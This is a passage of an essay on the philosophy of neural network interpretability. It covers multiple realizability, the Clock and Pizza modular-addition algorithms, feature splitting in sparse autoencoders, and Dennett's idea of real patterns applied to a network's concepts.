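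In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) reply that Bechtel and Mundale's notion of a brain state would have to be much broader to include artificial networks. A "prefrontal cortex" made of silicon would be a brain area defined purely by its function, which is the kind of state Putnam had in mind.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn claimed in 1988 that neural networks might at best implement the symbolic processes psychologists already described, and that psychologists could therefore ignore the details. McGrath and Russin accept that a function can have many implementations, but their main argument is that studying a particular one can still be informative. Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces or with coconuts. The pieces' shapes don't matter to someone who knows the rules, but someone working out the rules by watching would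 benefit from noticing that the eight pieces in the front row look the same. A coconut set might not offer this clue, but the clue from the wooden set would still be useful.

Interpretability researchers usually know what a network does and have to work out how, so the details of its activations and weights are evidence. Because of multiple realizability, they shouldn't assume that the next network will represent information in the same way, but that is no reason to doubt what they found in the one they studied.

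### The crab's stomach

Neuroscientists have found similar variation in animals. A small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern that drives muscles in the stomach. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strength of its connections and the properties of its cells. Widely different settings produced nearly indistinguishable rhythms.

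Marder's laboratory later warmed circuits taken from crabs. At moderate temperatures, the neurons fired with much the same relative timing in every animal, but above about 23°C the timing varied more between animals. The researchers suggested that heat had revealed existing differences between the circuits, which nobody could have inferred from the rhythm at ordinary temperatures. Similarly, the sum and difference networks agree on ordinary inputs but give different outputs when both inputs are one half.

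### The clock and the pizza

Hand-built examples and simulations show that different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, but not that training leads to different ones. The best-known test of whether it does uses modular addition, in which sums wrap round. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to do addition that wraps round at 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers around circles in activation space. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described an algorithm that uses such circles, now known as the Clock, which adds the angles of the two numbers. On a twelve-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 is.

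The second algorithm, the Pizza, averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the straight line across the circle from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1, such as 11 and 2, lies on the same line. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the pairs have different sums.

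The algorithms also predict different output scores. Let w be the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle. For an answer c, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both formulas give the correct answer the highest score, but the Pizza's score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network whose attention heads always weighted both inputs equally. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The Clock formula was the better fit for a network with ordinary attention. When they varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, they found a fairly sharp boundary between Clock and Pizza networks, which moved as the networks got wider.

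The two algorithms did not cover every network. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task passed the researchers' test for circular arrangements. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks solved the task.

### Two algorithms or one?

Later researchers disputed that these were two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, started from earlier evidence that, in these networks, the weighted sum that reaches each first-layer neuron is close to

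cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that the neuron has learned. If every neuron has equal shifts for its two inputs, the layer contains only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza's disc. If the shifts are independent, the layer keeps the two points separately, and the possible states form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A Clock, which needs the point at the combined angle, cannot occur under these conditions.

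They trained hundreds of networks and found that the shifts were nearly equal with both ordinary and constant attention. They also downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained models. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in a group of first-layer neurons, and the result was a disc. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

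This is strong evidence about the first layer, but it does not by itself explain why Zhong and colleagues' two models differed in how much their scores depended on the distance between a and b. Some variety also remains, because networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, learned the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc as a flattened torus and count all these networks as members of one family. This grouping is right about the geometry, but a layer that keeps a and b apart has variables that a layer holding only their sum lacks.

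McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the different networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. On their account, a network does something similar but approximate. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are near one another on that circle, and the circles together leave one candidate. They prove that a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the correct answer from the others by a reasonable margin, and the number of circles in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

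By this standard, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out one step of the same algorithm. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" includes. The shape that the layer's states form, whether a disc, a torus or a circle, doesn't depend on that definition, and researchers found it by examining the network.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

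Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to detect whether two networks share an algorithm without first finding out what it is. They make variants of each network by changing only parts that do not affect how it does the task. Then they check whether one network's activations, after the best linear map, are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0. If each is closer equally often, the score is 1, and the networks count as equivalent.

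They tested the method on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and then check the result in different ways, for instance by comparing neighbours or by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of these replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list. With three numbers, (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 1), which has no repeats, while (1, 2, 2) becomes (0, 1, 1), which repeats the 1.

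Each algorithm was compiled into a transformer, and 100 variants with 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 attention heads per layer were trained to preserve it. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Scores comparing pairs of networks were high when both used the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting group and the duplicate-finding group.

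So networks that behave nearly the same can work in clearly different ways internally, and a measurement can detect this even when the architectures vary. The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such variety, because Sun and Toneva chose the algorithms and trained the variants to keep them. The score of 0.43 is hard to interpret as a yes or no. It suggests that algorithms can be partly the same, as expected when they share a first step.

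They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had concluded that the GPT-2 models they studied share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. The average score was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If the method is right, researchers could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to the one with 2.8 billion.

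This agrees with the earlier work, but shared training data and design choices could also explain it, by making activations similar within a family whatever algorithm the models use for this task. Testing a task that both families are known to solve in the same way would help to separate the two explanations. Sun and Toneva also do not know why two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models.

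They prove that any two networks with the same behaviour are equivalent if we call networks equivalent whenever some description, at any level of detail, fits both. The description "take the input and produce the output" fits both networks. A comparison of algorithms therefore has to fix the level of detail in advance.

### From many networks to one

Pluralists might argue from this variety that a task does not determine the concepts a network uses for it, so there is no fact about which concepts a network uses. The premise that tasks do not determine concepts is well supported, at least for small networks. Researchers therefore cannot infer a network's concepts from its behaviour, however good that behaviour is, or assume that an explanation of one network holds for another. How far networks converge in practice is a separate question.

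A network can have a definite algorithm even if other networks solve the same task differently. To find that one network sorts and another looks for duplicates, we have to find something definite about each. Which solution a network learned may be an accident of its starting weights, but it is still a fact about that network, just as the strengths of the connections between a particular crab's neurons are facts about that crab.

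A better argument for pluralism starts from the flat directions. We ignore the difference between a ReLU with input weight 2 and output weight 3 and one with input weight 4 and output weight 1.5. It seems reasonable to also ignore the difference between the pear neuron and the fruit neuron, since we can convert either network into the other in small steps without changing its outputs. If we continue this way, we end up ignoring everything except behaviour, and any earlier stopping point may look like the observer's choice.

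But some stopping places have a basis in the network. No recoding turns the sum network's hidden layer into the difference network's, because each discards information that the other keeps. The pear and fruit networks hold the same information, so we have some choice about which variables to name. A single network therefore has several acceptable descriptions, and would have them even if no other network had been trained on the task.

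Redundancy inside one network might also support pluralism. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had three main circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with only one of them and 91.4% with all three. Each main circle also had a fainter partner, on which numbers nearly opposite each other on the main circle were close together. With all six circles, the network got every sum right. Zhong and colleagues describe this as several imperfect copies of an algorithm running in parallel and correcting one another's errors. McCracken and colleagues would call each circle a step in one algorithm. The second description seems better, because a circle that gets only a third of the sums right on its own is more like part of an algorithm than a copy of one.

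Sun and Toneva construct a clearer case of redundancy, a network that runs two complete circuits side by side and averages their outputs. A full description of this network includes both circuits, just as a full description of the exclusive-or network includes both pairs of neurons that it averages.

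## How finely should a network's concepts be divided?

Anyone who lists a network's concepts has to decide how detailed the list should be. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders decide this before training, when they set the number of entries in the dictionary. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared dictionaries of different sizes. One had an entry for base64, a code for writing computer files as strings of characters. A larger one had three base64 entries instead, for letters, digits and stretches that encode ordinary text. This is called feature splitting.

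The method has no built-in rule for where splitting should stop. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active entries, and extra entries usually reduce both. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every activation in the data reconstructs each activation perfectly with a single entry, but it is only a copy of the data. The dictionaries people use are far from this extreme. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites measurements averaging 1.5 to 3 entries per concept. But those averages depend on the dictionary sizes researchers chose to train, so they don't show where splitting should stop.

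### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

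To test completeness, they added the contribution of one entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the error falls, the entry holds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information and the combination counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two entries with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, they treated an entry as new if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

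By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 when this entry was inactive to 3.29 when it was active, while the larger dictionary's error rose only half as much.

The other entries overlapped with ones already in the smaller dictionary, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in for those. By adding the new entries and then swapping the overlapping ones, they turned the dictionary of 768 entries into one of 12,288 in stages, and both steps reduced the error on average.

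Larger dictionaries therefore cover more concepts than smaller ones, as well as dividing concepts more finely. The missing "make sure" entry doesn't count against the idea of a single ontology, since a short list can leave out entries that a longer one includes. But the line between new concepts and finer versions of old ones is only approximate. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.7 by looking at the data, and used 0.4 for Gemma.

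### Taking Einstein apart

Some entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary entries, which suggests that they combine concepts instead of dividing them. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example from Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and its activation for a blue square is the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active entries to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one.

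The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine-entry dictionary. A common version of the penalty adds up the strengths of the active entries. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has length 1, the six-entry dictionary's penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2. The combined direction has length √2, so the nine-entry dictionary's penalty is about 1.4 for the same perfect reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) makes the same point about a "red triangle" entry, and describes such combinations as an obstacle to finding a unique set of atomic features.

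In this example, the nine combinations are not equally good as a description of the network. Because each activation is a sum of two parts, the vectors must satisfy

blue square + red circle = blue circle + red square.

A network that stored nine unrelated patterns would almost certainly violate this equation, so the activations can show which account is right.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real model by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. This "meta" autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers tested these breakdowns by giving a language model the descriptions of the entries that made up a direction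 and asking which of five directions they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta autoencoder's entries also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

These results are good evidence that many entries in the large dictionary are not atomic, but weaker evidence about the network's own units, because the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. "Einstein" may share a direction with "scientist" and also have a part of its own that the network uses to recall facts about him. The size of the second dictionary was also a choice, and a larger one might split "science" too.

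Leask and colleagues conclude that simply training larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce canonical units, and that researchers should pick the dictionary size that suits their task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Splits that the network does not make

Dividing a concept further could reflect a distinction the network makes, or it could just lower the training loss. For example, the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a distribution on which a random dictionary with 1,000 entries has a lower loss than the best dictionary with two entries. A lower loss is therefore not evidence that the extra concepts exist in the network.

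Splitting can also leave gaps in the broad concept. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for dogs and another for poodles. When a poodle appears, the poodle entry can supply both the "dog" and "poodle" directions, so one fewer entry needs to be active. The "dog" entry then does not activate on poodles and represents only dogs other than poodles. Researchers call this feature absorption.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* helps to explain why broad and narrow concepts cause trouble. Dictionary learning favours features that can still take the same range of values when another feature is turned off. Features for "dog" and "poodle" break this condition, because nothing can be a poodle without being a dog. The training objective therefore works against the hierarchy that would make fine and coarse concepts compatible.

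Dictionaries that are too small distort concepts in a different way. If two concepts often occur together, a dictionary without room for both can reduce its error by merging them into one entry. So a small or large dictionary may not be a faithful summary, even at its own level of detail.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that a dictionary can split a concept in ways that don't follow the concept's own subdivisions, which they call feature sharding. For example, a dictionary might have no entry for colour but several for colour in different grammatical contexts, all of which write the same direction.

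Zhang and Wang studied one such pair in a dictionary of about 65,000 entries for Pythia-160M. One entry was active on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each entry's direction to the model's activations at places where neither entry was active. Both additions usually raised the model's score for the same word, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on average). The later layers responded to the two directions in much the same way, although the dictionary separated them. The test covered only one pair and one target word, but it bears directly on how finely to divide concepts, because it checks whether a distinction in the dictionary makes a difference to the network.

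### Tests of atomic units

Zhang and Wang also propose, as a general standard, that the entries should form a basis of "atomic interpretable units". Each entry should stand for one concept, each concept should have one entry, and only a few entries should be active at a time. When they evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders, the entries that contributed most to the activations were somewhat less interpretable than the rest. They gave a language model a description of an entry and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly the entry responds to them. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of entries and 64.1% for the others, compared with about 17% for guessing. The difference is small, but it persisted when they changed the descriptions and the judging model. Entries in the top quarter were also more likely to have near-duplicates.

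This standard does not determine how finely to divide concepts. Zhang and Wang define the right size as the "appropriate number of concepts" for a layer, and whether an entry stands for one concept depends on a target set fixed at a stated level of detail. An entry for all dogs passes if that set contains "dog", but fails if it contains forty breeds instead, because the entry then mixes forty concepts.

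*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by using synthetic data. The researchers generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 entries and the same sparsity. When all directions were equally common, one of four types of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, the best type recovered 43% and the rest 7% to 9%, mainly the most common directions. A researcher who knew the right number of concepts could therefore still recover the wrong ones.

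Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether standard scores can identify a good dictionary for a real model. They trained autoencoders whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These did about as well as ordinary autoencoders at producing entries with readable descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and at changing one fact about a subject without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

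Keeping directions "close to random" allows more learning than the phrase may suggest. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction at right angles to that starting point. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the fact-editing score fell to about 0.6. Still, readable entries don't show that a dictionary is the right size, since even a heavily constrained dictionary has them. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders in general.

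### The strong feature hypothesis

Researchers build very large dictionaries in the hope that splitting will end at a finite list of basic concepts. Smith calls this view the strong feature hypothesis and divides it into two claims. The first is that directions in activation space can describe everything a network computes. The second is that each of these directions stands for one concept a person could understand. If both were true, a long enough list of directions and their interactions would fully explain the network, and safety researchers could check the list for dangerous concepts.

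The hypothesis is a reasonable extrapolation from real successes. Researchers have found directions for many concepts and can change a model's behaviour by adjusting them. Before anyone tried a sparse autoencoder on a large model, theory also predicted that something like it would find readable directions. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but he objected in 2024 that many examples of a pattern do not show that everything follows it.

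One argument is that it is unclear what would make a concept basic. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" could be simpler or more complex than "dog". If nothing in the world or the network makes one of these concepts basic, a longer list of concepts is no closer to the true list.

Another argument concerns variables that don't correspond to anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions. A network could store such a count in a direction, but nobody would work out the direction's meaning by looking at the texts that activate it. This counts against the claim that every direction is readable, though the network could still have a finite list of directions.

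Smith's most far-reaching argument comes from Dennett, who held that a system can have knowledge without storing it as an explicit statement. A chess program needs some record of the board, but the rule for moving a knight could exist only in the way its parts interact. If every piece of knowledge required its own explicit representation, the system would need further knowledge to read each representation, and so on without end. Similarly, when the chess program AlphaZero ranks one move above another after searching thousands of positions, its reason may not be stored in any component.

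A defender can answer that the hypothesis was always about features and the connections between them, so the connections could encode how a knight moves. This seems right, but then a catalogue of concepts is not enough. The catalogue could still be unique, because a network might have exactly one set of variables and do much of its computation in ways that no variable represents.

Smith also noticed that an entry's role can depend on context. In a small model, some entries tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but seemed to have narrower meanings in the texts that activated them most strongly. If meanings shift with context, one dictionary for a whole layer could be the wrong kind of description.

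### One dictionary for every context?

In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) argues that a single dictionary may not describe a layer in every context. He took about 200,000 activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as it processed prose, web pages and code, and sorted them into 128 clusters. For each cluster, he used the 32 directions in which its activations varied most as axes.

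For neighbouring clusters, he compared two ways of translating coordinates on one set of axes into coordinates on the other. One uses only the angles between the axes, and the other is the translation that best fits the activations near the border between the two clusters. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average disagreement was 0.20 and the largest was 0.37. He then combined the disagreements around closed loops of clusters. If the local descriptions fitted together perfectly, every loop would score 0. The average was 0.55 over 84 loops, and still 0.46 over the 17 loops left after he dropped the least reliable translations. He reports that the measures also carry over to models from two other families.

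These measurements don't establish that the network's concepts change with context. The layer has 3,072 dimensions, and each cluster's summary keeps only 32. If those 32 axes captured a cluster's activations completely, the two translations would be nearly the same, because both would describe the same vectors on new axes. The disagreement therefore comes largely from what the summaries leave out. The loop score also depends on arbitrary choices. It multiplies matrices that use different clusters' axes, so flipping the sign of one axis in one cluster can change the result.

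The axes are also not learned features. A dictionary with tens of thousands of entries could hold the directions needed for both code and prose, and those irrelevant to a given text would stay inactive. Javidnia did train small dictionaries for 40 of the clusters, and proved that in about 35 of them some of the entries that matter for predictions must overlap. But the usual picture of superposition already includes overlap, which is expected when there are more features than dimensions.

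A more direct test would be to train one dictionary on code, another on prose and a third on both, then compare the separate pair with the joint one at the same total size and sparsity. Even if the separate dictionaries did better, a realist could say that the network has one definite set of concepts for code and another for prose.

### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

Williams and colleagues think the search for the right grain is mistaken. They point out that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing a mechanism, meaning the parts whose organised activities produce it, and that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. Someone studying a brain circuit can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event, while a cell biologist can explain that firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both levels are mechanistic, and the lower is no more real than the higher.

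On this view, a small dictionary and a large one could describe the same network at different levels of detail, so feature splitting need not be an anomaly. Which dictionary to use would depend on the researcher's aim.

A realist can accept all of this about levels. Describing the brain in terms of neurons is compatible with describing it in terms of ion channels, since the channels are part of how neurons work. Similarly, if "base64" divides neatly into letters, digits and encoded text, the single ontology would be the whole hierarchy, and a dictionary of any size would contain part of it.

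The hierarchy might have a lowest level. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, borrow this idea from physics, where a theory of a magnet can ignore details below a certain size. They distinguish the resolution a network acquires in training from the resolution a researcher's tool imposes, for example through dictionary size. They argue that a good tool may divide concepts more coarsely than the network does, but not more finely. The separate entries for "the" and possessives could be too fine a division, since the later layers treated the two directions alike.

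This is a research programme, and the existence of such a limit is a conjecture. Greenspan and colleagues cite hints of one, such as directions in which activations hardly vary, but observers may also disagree about how much variation to dismiss as noise. Greenspan and colleagues do not expect a single canonical way of moving from fine to coarse concepts. A language model's concepts could be organised by the length of text they cover, by depth in the network, or by something else.

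### Divisions that cross

The realist reply works only if the levels nest, but the pluralism that Williams and colleagues defend also covers models that cut across each other. An example with four simplified pets shows the difference.

| animal | dog? | young? | weighs about 4 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| puppy | yes | yes | yes |
| adult dog | yes | no | no |
| kitten | no | yes | no |
| adult cat | no | no | yes |

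Dividing animals into dogs and cats, and then dogs into puppies and adults, produces nested categories. Every puppy is a dog, so the finer division adds detail without contradicting the coarser one.

"Dog or cat" and "young or adult" cut across each other because each class in one contains members of both classes in the other, so neither division is a finer version of the other. Dividing the animals into puppies, kittens, adult dogs and adult cats is finer than both, but it can make a description of the network repetitive. If the network chooses a portion size by age alone, a description using these four kinds has to give the young animals' portion twice, for puppies and for kittens, and the adults' portion twice, for dogs and for cats.

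Crossing divisions need not conflict, since a network could represent both species and age. But any two columns of the table determine the third. One researcher could say that the network's concepts are species and age, from which it works out weight, while another could say that they are species and weight, from which it works out age. Both lists have two concepts and distinguish all four animals, and neither is a finer version of the other.

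The researchers can test these accounts with the interchange interventions described earlier. Suppose the first researcher is right and the activations for the four animals lie at the corners of a square, with species along one side and age along the other. Copying the age coordinate from a kitten into a run on an adult dog puts the network in the state it has for a puppy, so it should answer that the animal weighs about 4 kg. The 4 kg animals are at opposite corners, so no single direction in the square separates them from the others. The second researcher's account therefore fails if the alignment maps are linear.

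If the four points instead form a pyramid with a triangular base, each of the three concepts has its own direction. The activations alone then can't show which two are basic, so the researchers have to look at what the later layers use. If one later neuron responds to species, another to age and a third to weight, the network uses all three concepts, even though two would have been enough.

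## Are a network's concepts real patterns, and for whom?

The two researchers with the table of pets could settle their dispute by intervening on the network. Dennett considered a harder case, in which two observers describe the same thing differently, both predict it well, and nothing shows that either is wrong.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asks whether beliefs exist. People predict one another by assuming that others have beliefs and wants, but neuroscientists may never find a brain structure that is the belief that it will rain. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists find indispensable. He also admits that useless abstract points are easy to define, such as the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost, which has an exact location but no role in any science.

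Directions in activation space raise the same problem. A layer has infinitely many well-defined directions, so having a direction is not enough to make a concept one of the network's own.

### Bars behind the noise

Dennett's main example is a set of six pictures, or "frames", each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program made them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots along each row, which produces five black bars, and then adding different amounts of random noise. In one frame the noise hides the bars completely. Dennett declines to say that this frame still contains the pattern, even though the same program made it, because he thinks an observer must be able, in principle, to recognise a pattern.

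Dennett makes the idea of a real pattern precise by asking how many bits it takes to send someone a frame of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message might describe five bars and list the dots that don't fit. By his criterion, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

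The exceptions are what make this hard. If a fraction p of the dots are exceptions, scattered at random, the best code needs about

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per dot to record them. With a quarter of the dots flipped, this comes to 0.81 bits per dot, or about 730 bits for the frame, so mentioning the bars still saves space. With half of them flipped, it comes to a full bit per dot and mentioning the bars saves nothing.

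Two quite different patterns can pass this test on the same data. Suppose a sensor gives 1,024 yes/no readings. One rule takes 20 bits to state and is right 90% of the time, while another takes 200 bits and is right 95% of the time.

| description | bits for the rule | bits for the exceptions | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| list every reading | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| simple rule | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| complicated rule | 200 | 293 | 493 |

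Both rules halve the length of the message, so both patterns are real, yet the rules disagree on at least 51 readings. The complicated rule gives a message 7 bits shorter than the simple rule does, but only because there are 1,024 readings. With 500 readings, the simple rule would give the shorter message, at 254 bits against 343, and with 10,000, the complicated rule would, at about 3,060 bits against 4,710.

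Dennett anticipates an obvious way to cheat by calling the frames A to F and sending a single letter. That works only because the receiver already has the frames. A system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long, as long as the frames themselves. The alignment map in Sutter and colleagues' proof also compresses nothing, so the same reply applies to it.

### Two observers who both get rich

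Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with a 5% error rate. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with less work, which he could not do if his pattern were an illusion. Scientists also trade accuracy for simplicity when they use Newton's mechanics for a bridge, knowing that Einstein's is more accurate.

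In a second example, Jones and Brown interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Dennett argues that there may be no further order in their successes and failures that would let either of them improve. In that case the patterns they see are equally real, and an observer chooses between them on practical grounds.

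This claim is stronger than that of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who also tied the reality of beliefs to patterns in behaviour. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Converting a weather forecast from one scale to the other doesn't change what it predicts, whereas Ella's interpreters make different predictions about what she will do.

In the sensor example, Dennett's conclusion depends on which readings each rule gets wrong and whether those errors can be predicted. If the complicated rule is right wherever the simple one is, they disagree on 51 readings and the complicated rule is right on all of them, so it is simply more accurate. If their errors never overlap, they disagree on about 154 readings, and the simple rule is right on 51 of those. This supports Dennett's conclusion only if nothing identifies the 51 in advance. Otherwise, a third rule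 could choose between the two and be more accurate than either.

Dennett also concedes that, just before Ella acts, the details of her brain activity would favour one interpretation. He replies that anyone who used those details would no longer be predicting her from her beliefs. Interpreters of people have good practical reasons to stay at the level of beliefs, but interpretability researchers don't, since their job is to look inside. Examining a network's internals should therefore settle many conflicts between descriptions of its behaviour, as with the sum and difference networks.

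Measurement may not settle disagreements over which of a network's outputs are errors. In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree exactly on what a machine will do but describe it as running different programs, and so count different outputs as mistakes. He says there is no answer to which program it really runs. Similarly, if a network gives an unexpected answer for one odd pair of faces, no measurement of the network will settle whether that answer was an error.

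### Gliders and chess

Patterns at different levels can also be real at the same time. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square with exactly three "on" neighbours out of its eight turns on, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square turns off. If the only "on" squares are three in a horizontal row, the middle one has two "on" neighbours and stays on, while each end has only one and turns off. The squares directly above and below the middle have three and turn on. The row becomes a column, and the next step turns it back into a row.

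In Conway's Game of Life, a shape of five live squares called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. No square ever moves, but anyone who treats the glider as a moving object can predict the grid without computing every square. The prediction is slightly risky, because the glider could hit a stray live square and be destroyed.

In principle, someone could build a computer out of such shapes and run a chess program on it. An observer who knew this could predict which squares would turn on next by working out a good chess move, which is far easier than updating trillions of squares.

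In the Game of Life, the rule for single squares already predicts the grid perfectly, so gliders save work but add no accuracy. Similarly, anyone who has a network's weights can predict its output exactly by running it, so no concept can predict it better. To count as real, a concept has to predict the output nearly as well with a description a small fraction as long.

### Stricter criteria

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross adopted the idea of real patterns in 2007 as part of a realist account of science, but they did not want reality to depend on how much noise an observer tolerates. McAllister (2026) quotes their definition in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*. A real pattern must support predictions about cases not yet observed, and it must allow an encoding with less "logical depth" than a full list of the data. Logical depth is, roughly, how long a computer needs to reproduce the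 data from a very short description. In addition, no simpler real pattern may already predict the pattern. The definition considers what any physically possible device could do with the pattern, so it does not depend on human interests or eyesight.

The last condition removes redundant concepts. If a network represents a blue square as the sum of a "blue" direction and a "square" direction, a separate "blue square" entry predicts nothing that the other two don't. McAllister objects that the condition leaves at most one real pattern in any dataset and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. His reading seems too strong, since the condition excludes a pattern only if a simpler one predicts it. Two rules could both remain if each covers cases the other misses. Strict realism about patterns would therefore shorten the list of a network's concepts but wouldn't guarantee that only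 one list is correct.

A later proposal measures how long a program would have to be to read a pattern faithfully off a system's states, rather than how well the pattern compresses some data. Reading a rock as a word processor requires a program that contains the whole run, whereas reading a laptop as one requires a much shorter program. This measure helps distinguish between two algorithms that always give the same outputs. Neither compresses the outputs better than the other, but one may need a much shorter program to read it off the internal states.

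For neural networks, that program is the alignment map. The earlier finding that simpler maps suffice after training would mean that training makes the algorithm better instantiated. In the sum network, a very short program can read "a or b" off the hidden layer, but no program can read off "a without b". In the trained exclusive-or networks where two algorithms fitted perfectly, however, simple thresholds or groups of neurons were enough to read off both, so this criterion would count both as well instantiated.

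### Are patterns the interpreter's own work?

An instrumentalist can say that all these criteria only measure what is convenient for whoever is describing the system. Dennett attributes a similar view to Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders and even a prediction's success might be something that the players of a game agree to see. Dennett replies that followers of astrology also see a rich system of patterns, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. He adds that sailors off the coast of Maine do better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because only the chart represents the coast accurately.

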